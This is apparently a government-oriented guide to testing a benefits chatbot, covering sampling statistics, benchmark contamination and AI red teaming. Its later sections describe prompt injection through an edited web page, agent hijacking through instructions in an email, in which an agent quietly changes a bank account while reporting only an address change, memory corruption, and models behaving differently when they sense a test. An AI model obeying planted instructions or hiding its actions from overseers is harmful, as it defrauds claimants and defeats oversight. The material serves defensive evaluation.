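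Teams cannot avoid this work by setting the model's "temperature", which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, warns that outputs still vary at zero. One cause is the way a supplier's computers process requests in batches.

Testers also need a rule for combining several answers to one question. If the chatbot is right in three runs out of five, its average score on the question is 60 per cent. A majority rule would count the question as correct, as would pass@5, which needs only one correct answer in five attempts. A claimant usually asks once and acts on the reply, so the average is closest to her experience. Pass@5 suits work in which someone can check every attempt and keep the best, such as writing code. Before comparing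 a supplier's score with its own, an agency should find out which rule the supplier used.

A pass mark of 90 per cent is also somewhat arbitrary unless the agency knows how well people do the same job. Criterion 92 therefore suggests baseline testing, which compares the AI with a reference such as manual processing or an earlier version. The agency could ask its telephone staff the same 500 questions and have caseworkers mark all the answers without knowing which came from the chatbot.

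| | Staff right | Staff wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot right | 420 | 40 | 460 |
| Chatbot wrong | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 440 | 60 | 500 |

The chatbot scores 92 per cent and the staff 88 per cent. Because both answered the same questions, the testers can work out the margin of error from the 60 questions on which only one of them was right. The chatbot leads by 4 percentage points, plus or minus about 3, so it is probably better on average. But staff correctly answered 20 questions that the chatbot got wrong, and the agency should read these before it replaces any staff. These questions may all concern one benefit, or claimants whose first question leaves out a fact that a person on the telephone would ask about.

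### Testing without a list of correct answers

Caseworkers can't write a correct answer to every question a claimant might type. Metamorphic testing reduces the need for one. Testers change a question in a way whose effect they already know, and check whether the answer changes as it should. The Digital Transformation Agency suggests this method for generative AI and for other systems where nobody can specify an exact output. For the chatbot, testers might check these relations:

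- If they reword a question, the claimant's entitlement stays the same.
- If they add an irrelevant fact, such as the colour of her front door, it also stays the same.
- If they raise her savings from 9,000 to 11,000, above the limit of 10,000, she stops qualifying.
- If they ask for simpler language, the style changes but the dates and amounts do not.

Random variation can also change a system's answers. Suppose the verdict on eligibility changes in 30 of 200 reworded pairs, or 15 per cent. To find out how much of this comes from the wording, testers can ask another 200 questions twice without changing a word. If the verdict changes in 12 of those pairs, or 6 per cent, rewording accounts for roughly 9 of the 15 percentage points and random variation for the rest.

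Software can compare the two answers in a pair by converting each into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. This works fairly well for tone and subject, but "you qualify" and "you do not qualify" may have very similar vectors. For eligibility, it is safer to extract the verdict from each answer and compare the verdicts. Metamorphic testing also misses errors that the chatbot makes consistently. If the chatbot uses last year's savings limit in both versions of a question, the pair may still pass.

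Some evidence suggests that rewording deserves this attention. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. AI agents in these runs often coped with real technical faults, such as a connection timing out, but failed when researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. The researchers describe their findings as preliminary because they used a limited set of benchmarks.

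### Covering combinations of circumstances

Both methods still leave testers to choose which questions to ask. Teams testing ordinary software often measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that their tests run. Code coverage reveals little about a chatbot, because questions about housing and questions about carers run mostly the same lines. Under Criterion 93, agencies should recognise such limits and trace each test to a requirement, a design decision or a risk. If the risk register lists "the chatbot misleads a carer who works part-time" and no test refers to that entry, the team has found a gap in its testing.

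The number of combinations is a bigger obstacle. Suppose an answer depends on ten factors, such as the benefit, the claimant's age group, work and housing, and how she phrases the question. If each factor has four values, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, far too many to test.

Criterion 94 recommends combinatorial testing for this situation. In its most common form, testers make sure that every pair of values appears together in at least one test, on the theory that many faults need only one or two conditions to appear. With three factors of two values each, there are eight combinations, but four tests cover every pair:

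| Test | Work | Caring role | Housing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None | Rents |
| 2 | None | Carer | Owns |
| 3 | Part-time | None | Owns |
| 4 | Part-time | Carer | Rents |

The saving grows quickly with the number of factors. Ten factors make 45 pairs of factors, and each of those has 16 pairs of values, which makes 720 pairs to cover. One test covers 45 of them, so no set can have fewer than 16 tests. A set of 28 is enough, and testers can build one in two steps:

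1. They start with an orthogonal array, a standard table that covers every pair of values for five factors in 16 tests. They use each of its columns twice, which gives ten factors. The only pairs still missing are those in which a factor and its duplicate have different values.
2. There are 12 such pairs of values, and all five duplicated columns need the same 12. Twelve more tests, in which the first five factors have one value and their duplicates another, cover them all.

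Software builds the set and leaves out impossible cases, such as a 17-year-old who receives a pension. If testers ask each of the 28 questions ten times to allow for variation in the answers, they have 280 answers to mark, which takes a little over nine hours.

Pairwise testing can miss a fault that appears only when three conditions combine. In the small table, no test has a part-time worker who is a carer and owns her home, so the tests would miss a rule that goes wrong only for her. Covering every three-way combination of values for the ten factors would take at least 64 tests, and usually more. Testers also have to know which factors matter. The Department of Defense notes that these can be hard to identify in an opaque model and suggests asking subject experts. For the chatbot, caseworkers would know which circumstances interact in the rules, while test engineers might add factors such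 as spelling mistakes or very long messages.

A pairwise set also can't be used to estimate accuracy in live use, because it gives rare combinations as much weight as common ones. If the chatbot fails seven of the 28 questions, the share of claimants who get wrong answers may be higher or lower than 25 per cent. The agency needs the 28 questions to look for faults and a separate random sample of claimants' questions to estimate how often those faults occur.

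### The margin of error on 460 out of 500

Suppose the 500 questions are a random sample from call-centre records, and the chatbot answers each one once. The usual formula for a 95 per cent margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here, p is the score and n is the number of independent questions. With p = 0.92 and n = 500, the margin is about 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points, so the confidence interval runs from 89.6 to 94.4 per cent. If testers repeated the exercise many times with new samples, about 95 in 100 intervals would contain the chatbot's true accuracy.

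The pass mark of 450 is 90 per cent, and the interval starts just below that. The chatbot has passed, but its true accuracy could still be slightly under 90 per cent. A chatbot with a true accuracy of 88 per cent would score 450 or more about one time in ten.

A stricter rule would require the bottom of the interval to be at least 90 per cent. On 500 questions, this raises the pass mark to 462, so the chatbot narrowly fails with its score of 460. Because the choice of rule decides whether the chatbot passes, the agency has to make it before anyone sees the score.

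Under the stricter rule, however, a chatbot with a true accuracy of 92 per cent would pass only about four times in ten on 500 questions. To raise its chance of passing to 80 per cent, the agency would need about 1,500 questions and 50 hours of marking. If the chatbot's true accuracy were 95 per cent, about 180 questions would give it the same chance. An agency therefore needs more questions when a system's true accuracy is closer to the pass mark. Statisticians call this calculation power analysis, and the International Network recommends it for choosing the number of questions.

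Results from small groups of questions have much wider margins of error. The chatbot answered 31 of 50 questions on carers' benefits correctly, or 62 per cent, plus or minus about 13 points. That is far enough below the 90 per cent mark that bad luck is unlikely to explain it, but a near miss on one benefit may well be bad luck. If each of the 12 benefits had 50 questions and a pass mark of 45, a chatbot with a true accuracy of 92 per cent on every benefit would fail at least one in about 94 per cent of test rounds. When one benefit falls just short, the agency could test it again with a larger set of new questions and decide on that result alone.

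### When testers repeat the same questions

Writing good questions takes caseworkers a long time, so a team might write 100 and ask each of them five times. This also produces 500 answers, of which 460 may be right. But the answers are not independent, because a chatbot that gets a question wrong once will often get it wrong again.

The intra-question correlation measures how strongly answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. At zero, repeating a question is as informative as asking a new one, and at one it adds nothing. If the correlation is 0.6, the effective sample size is:

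500 ÷ (1 + (5 − 1) × 0.6) = 500 ÷ 3.4 ≈ 147

The margin of error is now about 4.4 points instead of 2.4, and the interval runs from 87.6 to 96.4 per cent. More repeats would hardly help:

| Questions × runs | Answers to mark | Effective sample | Margin at 92 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 × 1 | 500 | 500 | 2.4 points |
| 250 × 2 | 500 | 313 | 3.0 points |
| 100 × 5 | 500 | 147 | 4.4 points |
| 100 × 10 | 1,000 | 156 | 4.3 points |
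| 50 × 10 | 500 | 78 | 6.0 points |

The figure of 0.6 is an assumption, and testers should estimate the correlation from their own results. They can do this only if they repeat at least some questions.

Repeated runs also show whether a system fails predictably. Of two chatbots that both score 92 per cent, one may fail the same eight questions in 100 every time, while the other fails different questions in each run. The agency can pass the first chatbot's eight questions to staff, but it cannot do this for the second. Researchers at Princeton University ran each task five times for this reason, and want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. They found that overall reliability had improved only slightly in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, although accuracy had risen steadily. An agency that switches to a more accurate model should therefore not assume that it is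 also more consistent.

### Accuracy on the test and accuracy on similar questions

The right margin of error also depends on what the agency wants to know. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement of statistical guidance, distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse: benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the test's fixed set of questions, and generalised accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions.

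With 100 questions each asked five times, the 4.4-point margin applies to generalised accuracy. If the agency cares only about those 100 questions, it can ignore the luck of choosing them. That leaves only the variation between runs, and the margin shrinks to about 1.5 points. The simple formula, which treats all 500 answers as independent, gave 2.4 points, which is wrong for both purposes.

Benchmark accuracy is suitable for regression tests, which check whether version 1.5 does better than version 1.4 on the same questions. A decision to open the service to all claimants depends on generalised accuracy, because claimants will ask questions that are not in the test. The distinction also affects purchasing, because a supplier's lead on a published benchmark may not hold even for other questions of the same kind. In NIST's analysis, some pairs of language models differed significantly in benchmark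 accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

NIST's guidance demonstrates a method for estimating generalised accuracy, the generalised linear mixed model. In its simplest form, for a question that an AI model answers correctly with probability p:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = ability of the AI model − difficulty of the question

The statistical model is "mixed" because it treats each AI model's ability as fixed and the difficulties as random draws from a larger population of questions. If a chatbot answers questions of average difficulty correctly 92 per cent of the time, its ability on this scale is about 2.44, since ln(0.92 ÷ 0.08) ≈ 2.44. On a question two units harder, ability minus difficulty is 0.44, and the chance of a correct answer falls to about 61 per cent.

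NIST applied the method to results from 22 language models on three public benchmarks. It produced accuracy estimates similar to those from simpler methods, but with narrower margins. It also provided information that a single score conceals:

- Difficulty. On a set of advanced science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the models found each question. Caseworkers may be equally poor at guessing which questions the chatbot will get wrong. A question that every model fails may also have a mistake in its answer key.
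- Consistency. A group of models averaged roughly 83 per cent on two reasoning tasks, one about simple tables and one about logical arguments. Their answers to any one table question were more consistent, but performance varied more from one table question to another.

Mixed models are familiar in defence testing, where trials on the same day share the same weather and crew. *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* explains that even the simplest mixed model can allow for differences between days and still support conclusions beyond the days tested. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI, has built a related framework called HiBayES for results grouped at several levels, such as repeated runs within questions and questions within subjects. The institute warns that ignoring these levels can lead evaluators to overestimate or underestimate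 what an AI model can do.

The narrower margins depend on extra assumptions, such as how question difficulties are distributed. Testers can check some of these assumptions if they know how. An agency with one chatbot and no statistician could reasonably use the effective sample size instead, and keep mixed models for comparing several systems.

### When no test finds a harmful answer

Averages are less useful for rare, serious failures. Suppose testers put 300 independent questions to the chatbot and find no harmful answer, such as advice to stop paying rent. The usual margin formula gives zero, which would mean that the chatbot is perfectly safe. A better approach is to ask how high the true rate could be and still leave a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failures:

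(1 − rate)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so the rate is about 0.01

The test has therefore shown, at 95 per cent confidence, only that the rate of harmful answers is no higher than about 1 per cent. At 10,000 answers a week, that could be 100 harmful answers. A quick approximation is to divide three by the number of trials:

| Trials with no harmful answer | Highest plausible rate | Harmful answers a week at that rate |
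|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |

Marking 30,000 answers by hand would take 1,000 hours at two minutes each. The calculation also assumes that markers recognise every harmful answer and that the trials are independent. If markers miss half of the harmful answers, 300 clean results are compatible with a harmful-answer rate of about 2 per cent. Asking 30 questions ten times each does not produce 300 independent trials.

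Random testing is therefore a slow way to find rare harm. Deliberately searching for failures is faster, but it does not measure how often they occur in ordinary use. If a red team gets 12 harmful answers in 300 attempts, claimants will not necessarily get them 4 per cent of the time, because the team chose its attempts to cause failures. An agency that faces a severe but rare harm needs both kinds of testing, and probably a safeguard that does not depend on the model, such as a fixed message from staff whenever someone mentions eviction.

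### What NIST advises on benchmarks

In January 2026, NIST's AI centre published a draft of more general advice, NIST AI 800-2. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the advice is voluntary and covers three stages: defining the objective and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Comments closed on 31 March. In early December, NIST's news list contained newer drafts on other subjects but no final version of NIST AI 800-2.

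The draft recommends that evaluators write down what they want to measure and how they will use the result before they choose a benchmark. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that, according to the draft, automated benchmarks work best on structured tasks with stable answers that evaluators can verify. They work less well for subjective or changing tasks and for systems that people use together with AI. The benefits chatbot falls between the two. Software can check its answers about payment rates, but the correct answers change every April, and no automated score can establish whether a worried claimant understood the reply.

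For the evaluation itself, the draft's principles include comparability between models, similarity to real use and control of costs. These can conflict. Giving two models identical instructions can make the comparison unfair, because the instructions may suit one of them better. The International Network's guidance, which builds on the draft, recommends always marking outputs in the same way and deciding how far to standardise the instructions according to the purpose of the evaluation. An agency that has already fixed its instructions should use them with both models, while one that is still choosing a supplier could give each model instructions that suit it.

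Adjusting instructions creates another risk. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of the chatbot's instructions on the same 100 questions, and all 20 have a true accuracy of 90 per cent. If their scores vary independently, the best will score about 95 or 96 by luck alone. The International Network describes the failure to use separate questions for adjustment and for the final result as one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests three sets as a starting point:

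- an exploratory set of two to five questions, for manual experiments
- a tuning set of 70 to 80 per cent of the questions, for adjusting instructions and settings
- an evaluation set of 20 to 30 per cent, which nobody examines until the adjustments are finished

With 500 questions, this split leaves 100 to 150 for the final result, with a margin of error of 4 to 5 points. According to the guidance, the number of questions in each set matters more than the percentages. A benefits agency that makes few adjustments might tune on 100 questions and keep nearly 400 for the final test, which reduces the margin to about 2.7 points.

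The draft also recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and limiting claims to what the benchmark covers. The agency needs to keep every question and answer as well as the scores, because it may later find errors in the marking. Princeton's researchers found grading errors in a well-known customer service benchmark. When they removed the affected tasks, almost all the AI agents appeared better at predicting their own failures. If software or a judge model marks the chatbot's answers, caseworkers should check a representative sample of the marks.

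### Keeping test questions out of training

A model may also score well because its training data included the test questions or close copies of them, a problem called contamination. If the benefits agency published its 500 questions with correct answers, a supplier might collect that page, along with millions of others, as training data. The next version of the model could then reproduce the published answers but still fail on a slightly different case.

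An agency can look for contamination by writing new questions of the same type. If the chatbot scores 92 per cent on 500 old questions and 84 per cent on 500 new ones, chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The new questions may be harder, so caseworkers should first match the two sets for subject and difficulty. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of whether language-model benchmarks measure what they claim to, recommends preparing for contamination instead of assuming it will not happen.

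Keeping test questions private is the main protection, but it is incomplete when an agency rents its model, because every question passes through the supplier's computers. The contract should forbid the supplier to train on the questions, and the agency should replace some of them each year. A model that can search the web during a test may also find the answers there, and NIST's draft treats the decision to allow internet access as particularly consequential. The chatbot cannot work without its search tool, so its testers should restrict the tool to the agency's rule pages and make sure that no test answers are among them.

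A neutral body can also keep the test questions. In July 2026, NIST (2026) launched its AI Technology Evaluation, which tests models on data that their developers cannot see. Data providers supply an unpublished dataset and a task, and model providers submit models for NIST to run in a closed environment. NIST commits on the programme's website, *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, to protect the datasets and models as controlled unclassified information, a US category for sensitive material that is not secret.

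The programme is still small. In its road map, NIST (2026) describes a launch with three tests and results from one model, and plans to expand to hundreds of tasks. The first three tests involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST intends to publish each model's scores with measures of uncertainty.

A benefits agency might eventually supply claimants' questions, with personal details removed, and learn without publishing them how leading models answer. It will probably have to wait, because the first phase accepts very few new tests. The results would cover only the models, not the agency's whole system.

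### How far the results carry

NIST warns that scores in its programme "should not be expected to be similar" on new data and tasks. The same caution applies to the chatbot's 92 per cent. The margin of 2.4 points covers only random variation between samples, not marking mistakes, later changes to the model, or differences between the people in the sample and the people who use the service.

Testing conditions can differ from real ones in ways that are hard to see. The International Network notes that the same model may have materially different capabilities when run by different companies, for example because one has compressed it to save money, so a score from one host may not apply to another. A model may also behave differently when a question suggests that it is being tested. Tidy questions in a fixed format could suggest this to the chatbot, which is another reason to use claimants'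 own words.

Under criterion 94, agencies should understand the limits of artificial data and of small real-world samples, and record why they chose their real-world cases. For the chatbot, a useful record would read: "Release 1.4 answered 92 per cent of 500 questions correctly, plus or minus 2.4 points. We drew the questions at random from English-language calls in February, and two caseworkers marked each answer." An official could see from this that the test included no written questions, no languages other than English and nobody who avoids the telephone.

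If the agency knows that its users will differ from the sample, it can sometimes adjust the result by weighting each group's accuracy by the group's expected share of live questions, as it does when it estimates weekly errors in the live service. If carers asked 10 per cent of the sampled questions but will ask 20 per cent of the live ones, the expected accuracy falls from 92 to about 89 per cent, which is below the pass mark.

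This adjustment works only for groups that the sample contains. Drawing 50,000 questions from the same call records would cut the margin of error to about a quarter of a percentage point, but it would provide no evidence about claimants who have never called. To learn how the chatbot serves those claimants, the agency has to find some and ask them to use it.

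## What is AI red teaming, and where does it fit in testing?

AI red teaming is an authorised attempt to make a system fail or cause harm. Red teamers search directly for the rare, serious failures that random samples of claimants' questions are slow to reveal. They write up each weakness as a finding, with steps to reproduce it and a severity rating.

### How the term reached AI

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name "red teaming" to Kriegsspiel, a war game adopted by the Prussian army in 1812, in which blue pieces represented Prussian forces and red pieces the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency brought the idea into computing in the 1980s, when its red teams simulated attacks on classified systems.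 After the intelligence failures of the early 2000s, the US Army began training officers to challenge their own side's plans.

A red team could therefore attack a system or argue against a plan. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe another influence in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*. From the mid-2000s, web companies released software faster, tested it less beforehand and relied more on the public to report faults. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, AI developers borrowed from all of these practices and called the result red teaming.

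### Competing definitions

Security specialists use "red teaming" to mean simulated attacks. *AI Red Teaming* (2024), a memo from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, describes the aim as finding and countering weaknesses before an adversary can exploit them.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, used a wider definition that covered harmful or discriminatory outputs and undesirable behaviour as well as security flaws. Some security specialists reject this usage. One told Singh and colleagues that his community does not accept work on fairness or transparency as red teaming. Another practitioner said nobody knows how to red-team for normal users, who mean no harm.

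Majumdar and colleagues define red teaming even more broadly, as a critical thinking exercise that starts before anyone builds the system and examines the organisation as well as the technology.

Each of these definitions would give the benefits agency's red team a different task. Under the first, the team would check whether a fraudster could make the chatbot direct claimants to a false website. Under the second, it would also check whether the chatbot could give a frightened claimant advice that makes her lose her home. Under the third, it would ask whether the agency needs a chatbot at all, or whether clearer letters would answer most questions.

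A supplier can truthfully call its model "red-teamed" after doing only the first kind of work. An agency's strategy should therefore define the term and require reports to list the harms the team looked for. It is clearest to use "red teaming" for the first two activities, which need a working system, and "design critique" for the third.

### CISA's position

Spring and Bawa, two officials at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), argued in *AI Red Teaming* that red teaming is part of AI testing, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV), which is itself part of software TEVV. They wanted AI specialists to use four decades of software testing experience instead of setting up a parallel process. On 27 November 2024, Edwards (2024) reported on their post in *CISA Says Software TEVV Can Be Used for AI System Evaluation*.

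They answered three common reasons for treating AI separately:

- Safety: ordinary software can also kill. In 1986, flaws in the software of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths.
- Validity and reliability: engineers already test whether automatic braking software copes with slick roads and unexpected pedestrians.
- Unpredictability: ordinary programs can also behave erratically. In a race condition, for example, operations happen in the wrong order, and engineers may struggle to reproduce the fault.

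These arguments are convincing about organisation but weaker on method. If red teamers use the same register and version numbers as other testers, the official approving the chatbot sees all the evidence together. But while a programmer who fixes a race condition can usually identify the faulty code and explain why the fix works, a team that edits the chatbot's instructions to block an attack can't show in the same way that a reworded attack will fail. Spring and Bawa accept that AI needs different tools and techniques, so they disagree less with AI specialists than their main claim suggests.

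Official guidance from 2025 and 2026 still treats red teaming as part of testing and evaluation but does not repeat CISA's full hierarchy. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) treats it as one method of evaluating AI safety and an extension of conventional security red teaming. In Australia, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 28* includes it in the testing stage.

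The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), which advises on cyber security, published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies in May 2026. It has separate headings for testing, evaluation and red teaming, but does not say whether any of these is part of another. Two months later, ASD (2026) listed red teaming, adversarial testing and security assessments in a single recommendation. Neither document contradicts CISA.

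In CISA's definition, Spring and Bawa call red teaming a third-party evaluation, while the Japan AI Safety Institute also accepts an internal team if its lead is independent of the system's manager. The Japanese rule is more practical for an agency that can't hire outsiders for every system.

### The case for starting earlier

Majumdar and colleagues accept CISA's hierarchy but argue that testing something already built misses the original purpose of red teaming, which was to challenge a plan while people could still change it. They want critics to examine a system at seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the critics would ask whether the problem needs AI, who might misuse the system, and what its owners could never allow it to do.

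An early critique can remove a whole class of attacks. Suppose the chatbot's designers plan to connect it to claimants' records so that it can give personal answers. Six people meeting for half a day might conclude that general answers are enough for the first release. Without the connection, no attacker can use the chatbot to extract those records. A red team that arrived after the developers had built the connection could only recommend stronger safeguards or an expensive redesign.

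The paper makes a conceptual argument and does not measure whether early critiques prevent failures. It also acknowledges that its approach needs organisational change and that methods from cybersecurity may not fully transfer to AI. But a critique takes half a day, much less than a redesign, so an agency can reasonably adopt it without waiting for better evidence. The agency should still attack the finished system, because a group discussing a diagram will not discover how a language model responds to an unusual request.

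### An exercise from permission to retest

The Japan AI Safety Institute sets out 15 steps for red teaming systems built on language models. The benefits agency could follow a shorter version before it opens release 1.4 of the chatbot to the public.

The team first needs written authorisation, since attacking a computer system without permission can be a crime. The proposal to management gives the purpose, systems in scope, schedule, cost and team members. If outsiders take part, their contract should cover confidentiality, subcontracting and liability. The supplier's terms also apply to the rented model and may limit the number of requests. Everyone agrees beforehand what would stop the exercise, whom to call, and how to recognise a real attack that happens during the exercise.

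The team then writes a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, what they want and how they could reach the system. Caseworkers should help write it, because they know which mistakes hurt claimants most.

| Person | Aim | Route | What counts as a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster who can edit a page that the search tool reads | Send claimants to a false website | Instructions hidden in the page | The chatbot gives a claimant the false address |
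| Stranger | Learn about another claimant | Ordinary chat | The chatbot reveals a detail from someone else's conversation |
| Claimant who means no harm | Avoid eviction | Ordinary chat | The chatbot gives advice that could cost her her home |

Writing the last column in advance prevents later arguments about whether an attack really worked.

The attack planner leads the team and needs to know both AI and conventional security. Other members contribute knowledge of benefits, data and law. Majumdar and colleagues report that most employees doing this work have limited expertise in languages, law or ethics, and that harmful content can affect them psychologically. The benefits agency could add a caseworker and a speaker of a second language, and limit each person's hours on disturbing material.

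Next, the agency decides how much the team may know. In black-box testing, the team has no inside knowledge of the system, like an outside attacker. In white-box testing, it knows the system's design and internal settings, and in grey-box testing it has partial knowledge. The agency can usually test a rented model only as a black box, but it can show the team its own instructions, search settings and code. This access partly makes up for a short exercise, since a real attacker may have months to learn what the team must learn in two weeks. The team should normally work on a separate copy of the service so that its attacks never affect the answers claimants receive, although the copy may behave differently from the live system.

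The sessions can begin with automated tools that try many known attacks. These tools often report false successes, so experts check the results by hand. The experts then attack the whole service, using each response to decide what to try next. If the language model writes the fraudster's false address but a filter removes it before the claimant sees it, the team records a weakness in the model and notes that the service as a whole resisted the attack.

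An attack may work only some of the time, so the team should decide in advance how many times to repeat each successful one, and keep the full conversation, the system version and the settings. If an attack works once in 20 attempts on average, 20 repeats will all fail about 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰), so failing to reproduce it is a poor reason to delete the finding.

A finding in the final report might read as follows:

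- Weakness: the chatbot repeats a false web address from an edited page.
- Version: release 1.4, on the test copy.
- Reproduced: 14 of 20 attempts.
- Severity: high, because one edited page could affect many claimants.
- Detection: operations staff did not notice the attack.
- Evidence: full steps in a restricted file.
- Repair: search team, by 12 June.

The severity rating combines the likely damage with how easily someone could carry out the attack. Under the Japanese procedure, the red team reports its results, and the system's manager then writes the final report, which assesses the risk to the organisation. This gives a manager who wants to launch on time considerable influence over the ratings, so the official who approves the launch should also receive the red team's own report. If the team finds something urgent, it should tell the people responsible immediately.

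The agency can also make repairs in stages. That day, it might restrict who can edit the pages, then block unfamiliar web addresses within a week, and later change how the model handles text from the search tool. The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends combining several defences because no single filter is certain to work.

Finally, the team turns the finding into a regression test. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI agents, warns that red teaming is often episodic, so a team may find a weakness once and never check later versions for it. Repeating the original attack is not enough, because developers may have blocked only its exact wording. The red team could write ten variations and withhold five from the developers. Even if the original attack fails 20 times out of 20 after the fix, it could succeed up to about 14 per cent of the time, at 95 per cent confidence. The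 agency should therefore run the test on every new version.

### When to hold the exercise

The design critique comes before the agency signs a contract or writes much code. The main exercise should follow the functional tests, because otherwise the red team will spend its time reporting broken links and missing pages. The exercise also needs a fixed version of the system, or the developers may change it before anyone can reproduce a finding.

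The red-team exercise must end early enough for repairs. If the governance board meets in week 12, functional testing could finish in week 5 and the red team could work in weeks 6 and 7. Developers would have weeks 8 to 10 for repairs, and testers could retest in week 11. The repairs would produce a new version, release 1.5, so the board's evidence must include the tests on that release. An exercise in week 11 would leave the board to choose between delaying the launch and accepting known faults.

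The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends further exercises when new threats appear, when inputs drift, or when a team changes the model, its instructions or its defences. Not all of these exercises need two weeks. If the agency replaces only the search tool, the team could spend two days on attacks that use retrieved pages and run the regression tests for everything else. MITRE recommended in 2024 that independent teams examine high-risk systems before US federal agencies acquire them and again during use. It also cautioned that repairs after an exercise make a system "safer" only in the areas the team investigated.

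### Why a count of findings is not a failure rate

The number of findings from a red-team exercise does not measure how often a system fails in ordinary use, because the team's attempts are not a sample of that use. The number also depends on how long the team worked and how it counted. If 15 successful attacks exploit the same weakness in a search tool, one team may report 15 findings and another only one. A fall from 12 findings to six between two exercises may mean only that the second was half as long.

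Attack success rates, the share of attacks that succeed, look more precise. But Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found that people often compare rates that measure different things. Three choices can change the result:

- The threat model. A rate for attacks by strangers is not comparable with a rate for attacks by staff who can edit the rule pages.
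- The number of attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success. A team that tries each attack once will report a rate of about 5 per cent. A team that tries each one 50 times and counts any success will report about 92 per cent (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) for the same chatbot.
- The judge. Suppose ten of 1,000 attacks really succeed. A judge model that recognises all ten but wrongly flags 3 per cent of the rest will report about 40 successes, four times the true number.

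Two rates are comparable only if all these choices match and the judge is accurate enough. The agency could meet these conditions for releases 1.4 and 1.5 by running the same attacks on each the same number of times and having people check the judge's marking. It probably can't meet them for two suppliers' published figures.

If a red team finds no flaws, the system may still have some. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), flaws are often missed, particularly when teams have limited access or resources. Results can also depend on who is on the team, their instructions, the number of rounds and the model's access to tools. A report of no findings should therefore describe the effort behind it, for example "four people, ten days, English only, no access to the model's internal settings".

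### What benchmarks miss

A red teamer can base each question on the previous answer, while a benchmark can contain only questions that somebody thought of beforehand. Suppose a red teamer notices that the chatbot quotes a payment rate the government has not yet announced. She asks where the rate came from and discovers that the search tool can read a folder of draft pages. The benchmark had no question about draft pages because nobody knew the tool could reach them.

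Attackers also change their methods once developers defend against the known ones. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* gives this as a reason to keep updating evaluations. A model may score well on old attacks because its developers prepared for those specific attacks.

Benchmarks are nevertheless better for common harms. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated how far a test result can change a reasonable person's belief about a system's safety. Finding no failures on a modest benchmark can be stronger evidence about frequent harms than reproducing a single failure. Current benchmarks are several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic harms.

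Suppose officials use the 300 random questions to find out whether the chatbot gives a harmful answer once in 100 questions or once in 10,000. A chatbot with the higher rate would pass all 300 about 5 per cent of the time, and one with the lower rate about 97 per cent of the time, so a pass is about 20 times as likely from the safer chatbot. But if the possible rates are one in 10,000 and one in a million, a chatbot with either rate would pass at least 97 per cent of the time, and a pass would barely help officials tell which rate is correct.

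Kaur applied the same reasoning to red teaming. A method that breaks nearly every system, safe or unsafe, does little to distinguish between them. In the competition that CAISI described, for instance, participants found at least one successful attack on every model, so knowing that a model could be attacked could not help an agency choose a supplier. A successful attack is still useful for repair, because it reveals a particular weakness.

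### When the system is an agent

When an AI system can take actions, the red team has to examine what it did, because its final message may look normal. Suppose the benefits agency builds an agent that reads claimants' emails and updates their records. An attacker could put instructions in an email, and the agent might follow them as if they came from staff. CAISI calls this agent hijacking. The agent could truthfully reply that it had updated an address, without mentioning that it had also changed the bank account that receives the payments. The team should therefore compare the records before and after each attack.

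It also needs a sandbox, an isolated copy with invented claimants and no connection to real payments. Before each attempt, the team restores the records, the tools and the agent's memory to the same starting point. Otherwise, an instruction the agent stored during one test could affect a later one. The Digital Transformation Agency requires agencies to evaluate how AI agents use memory and tools, including whether they choose the right tool and give it accurate details. A red team can go further by trying to corrupt the memory or by making a tool return false information.

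ASD recommends evaluating agents at different levels of autonomy, with different tools, and with and without other agents present. The number of tests grows quickly. For example, three levels of autonomy and four sets of tools, each tested with and without other agents, make 24 arrangements. Ten attacks on each arrangement, repeated five times, make 1,200 runs. If each run takes six minutes to check, checking them all would take 120 hours. The team could start with the arrangement the agency plans to use and the one with the most permissions, which together need only 100 runs.

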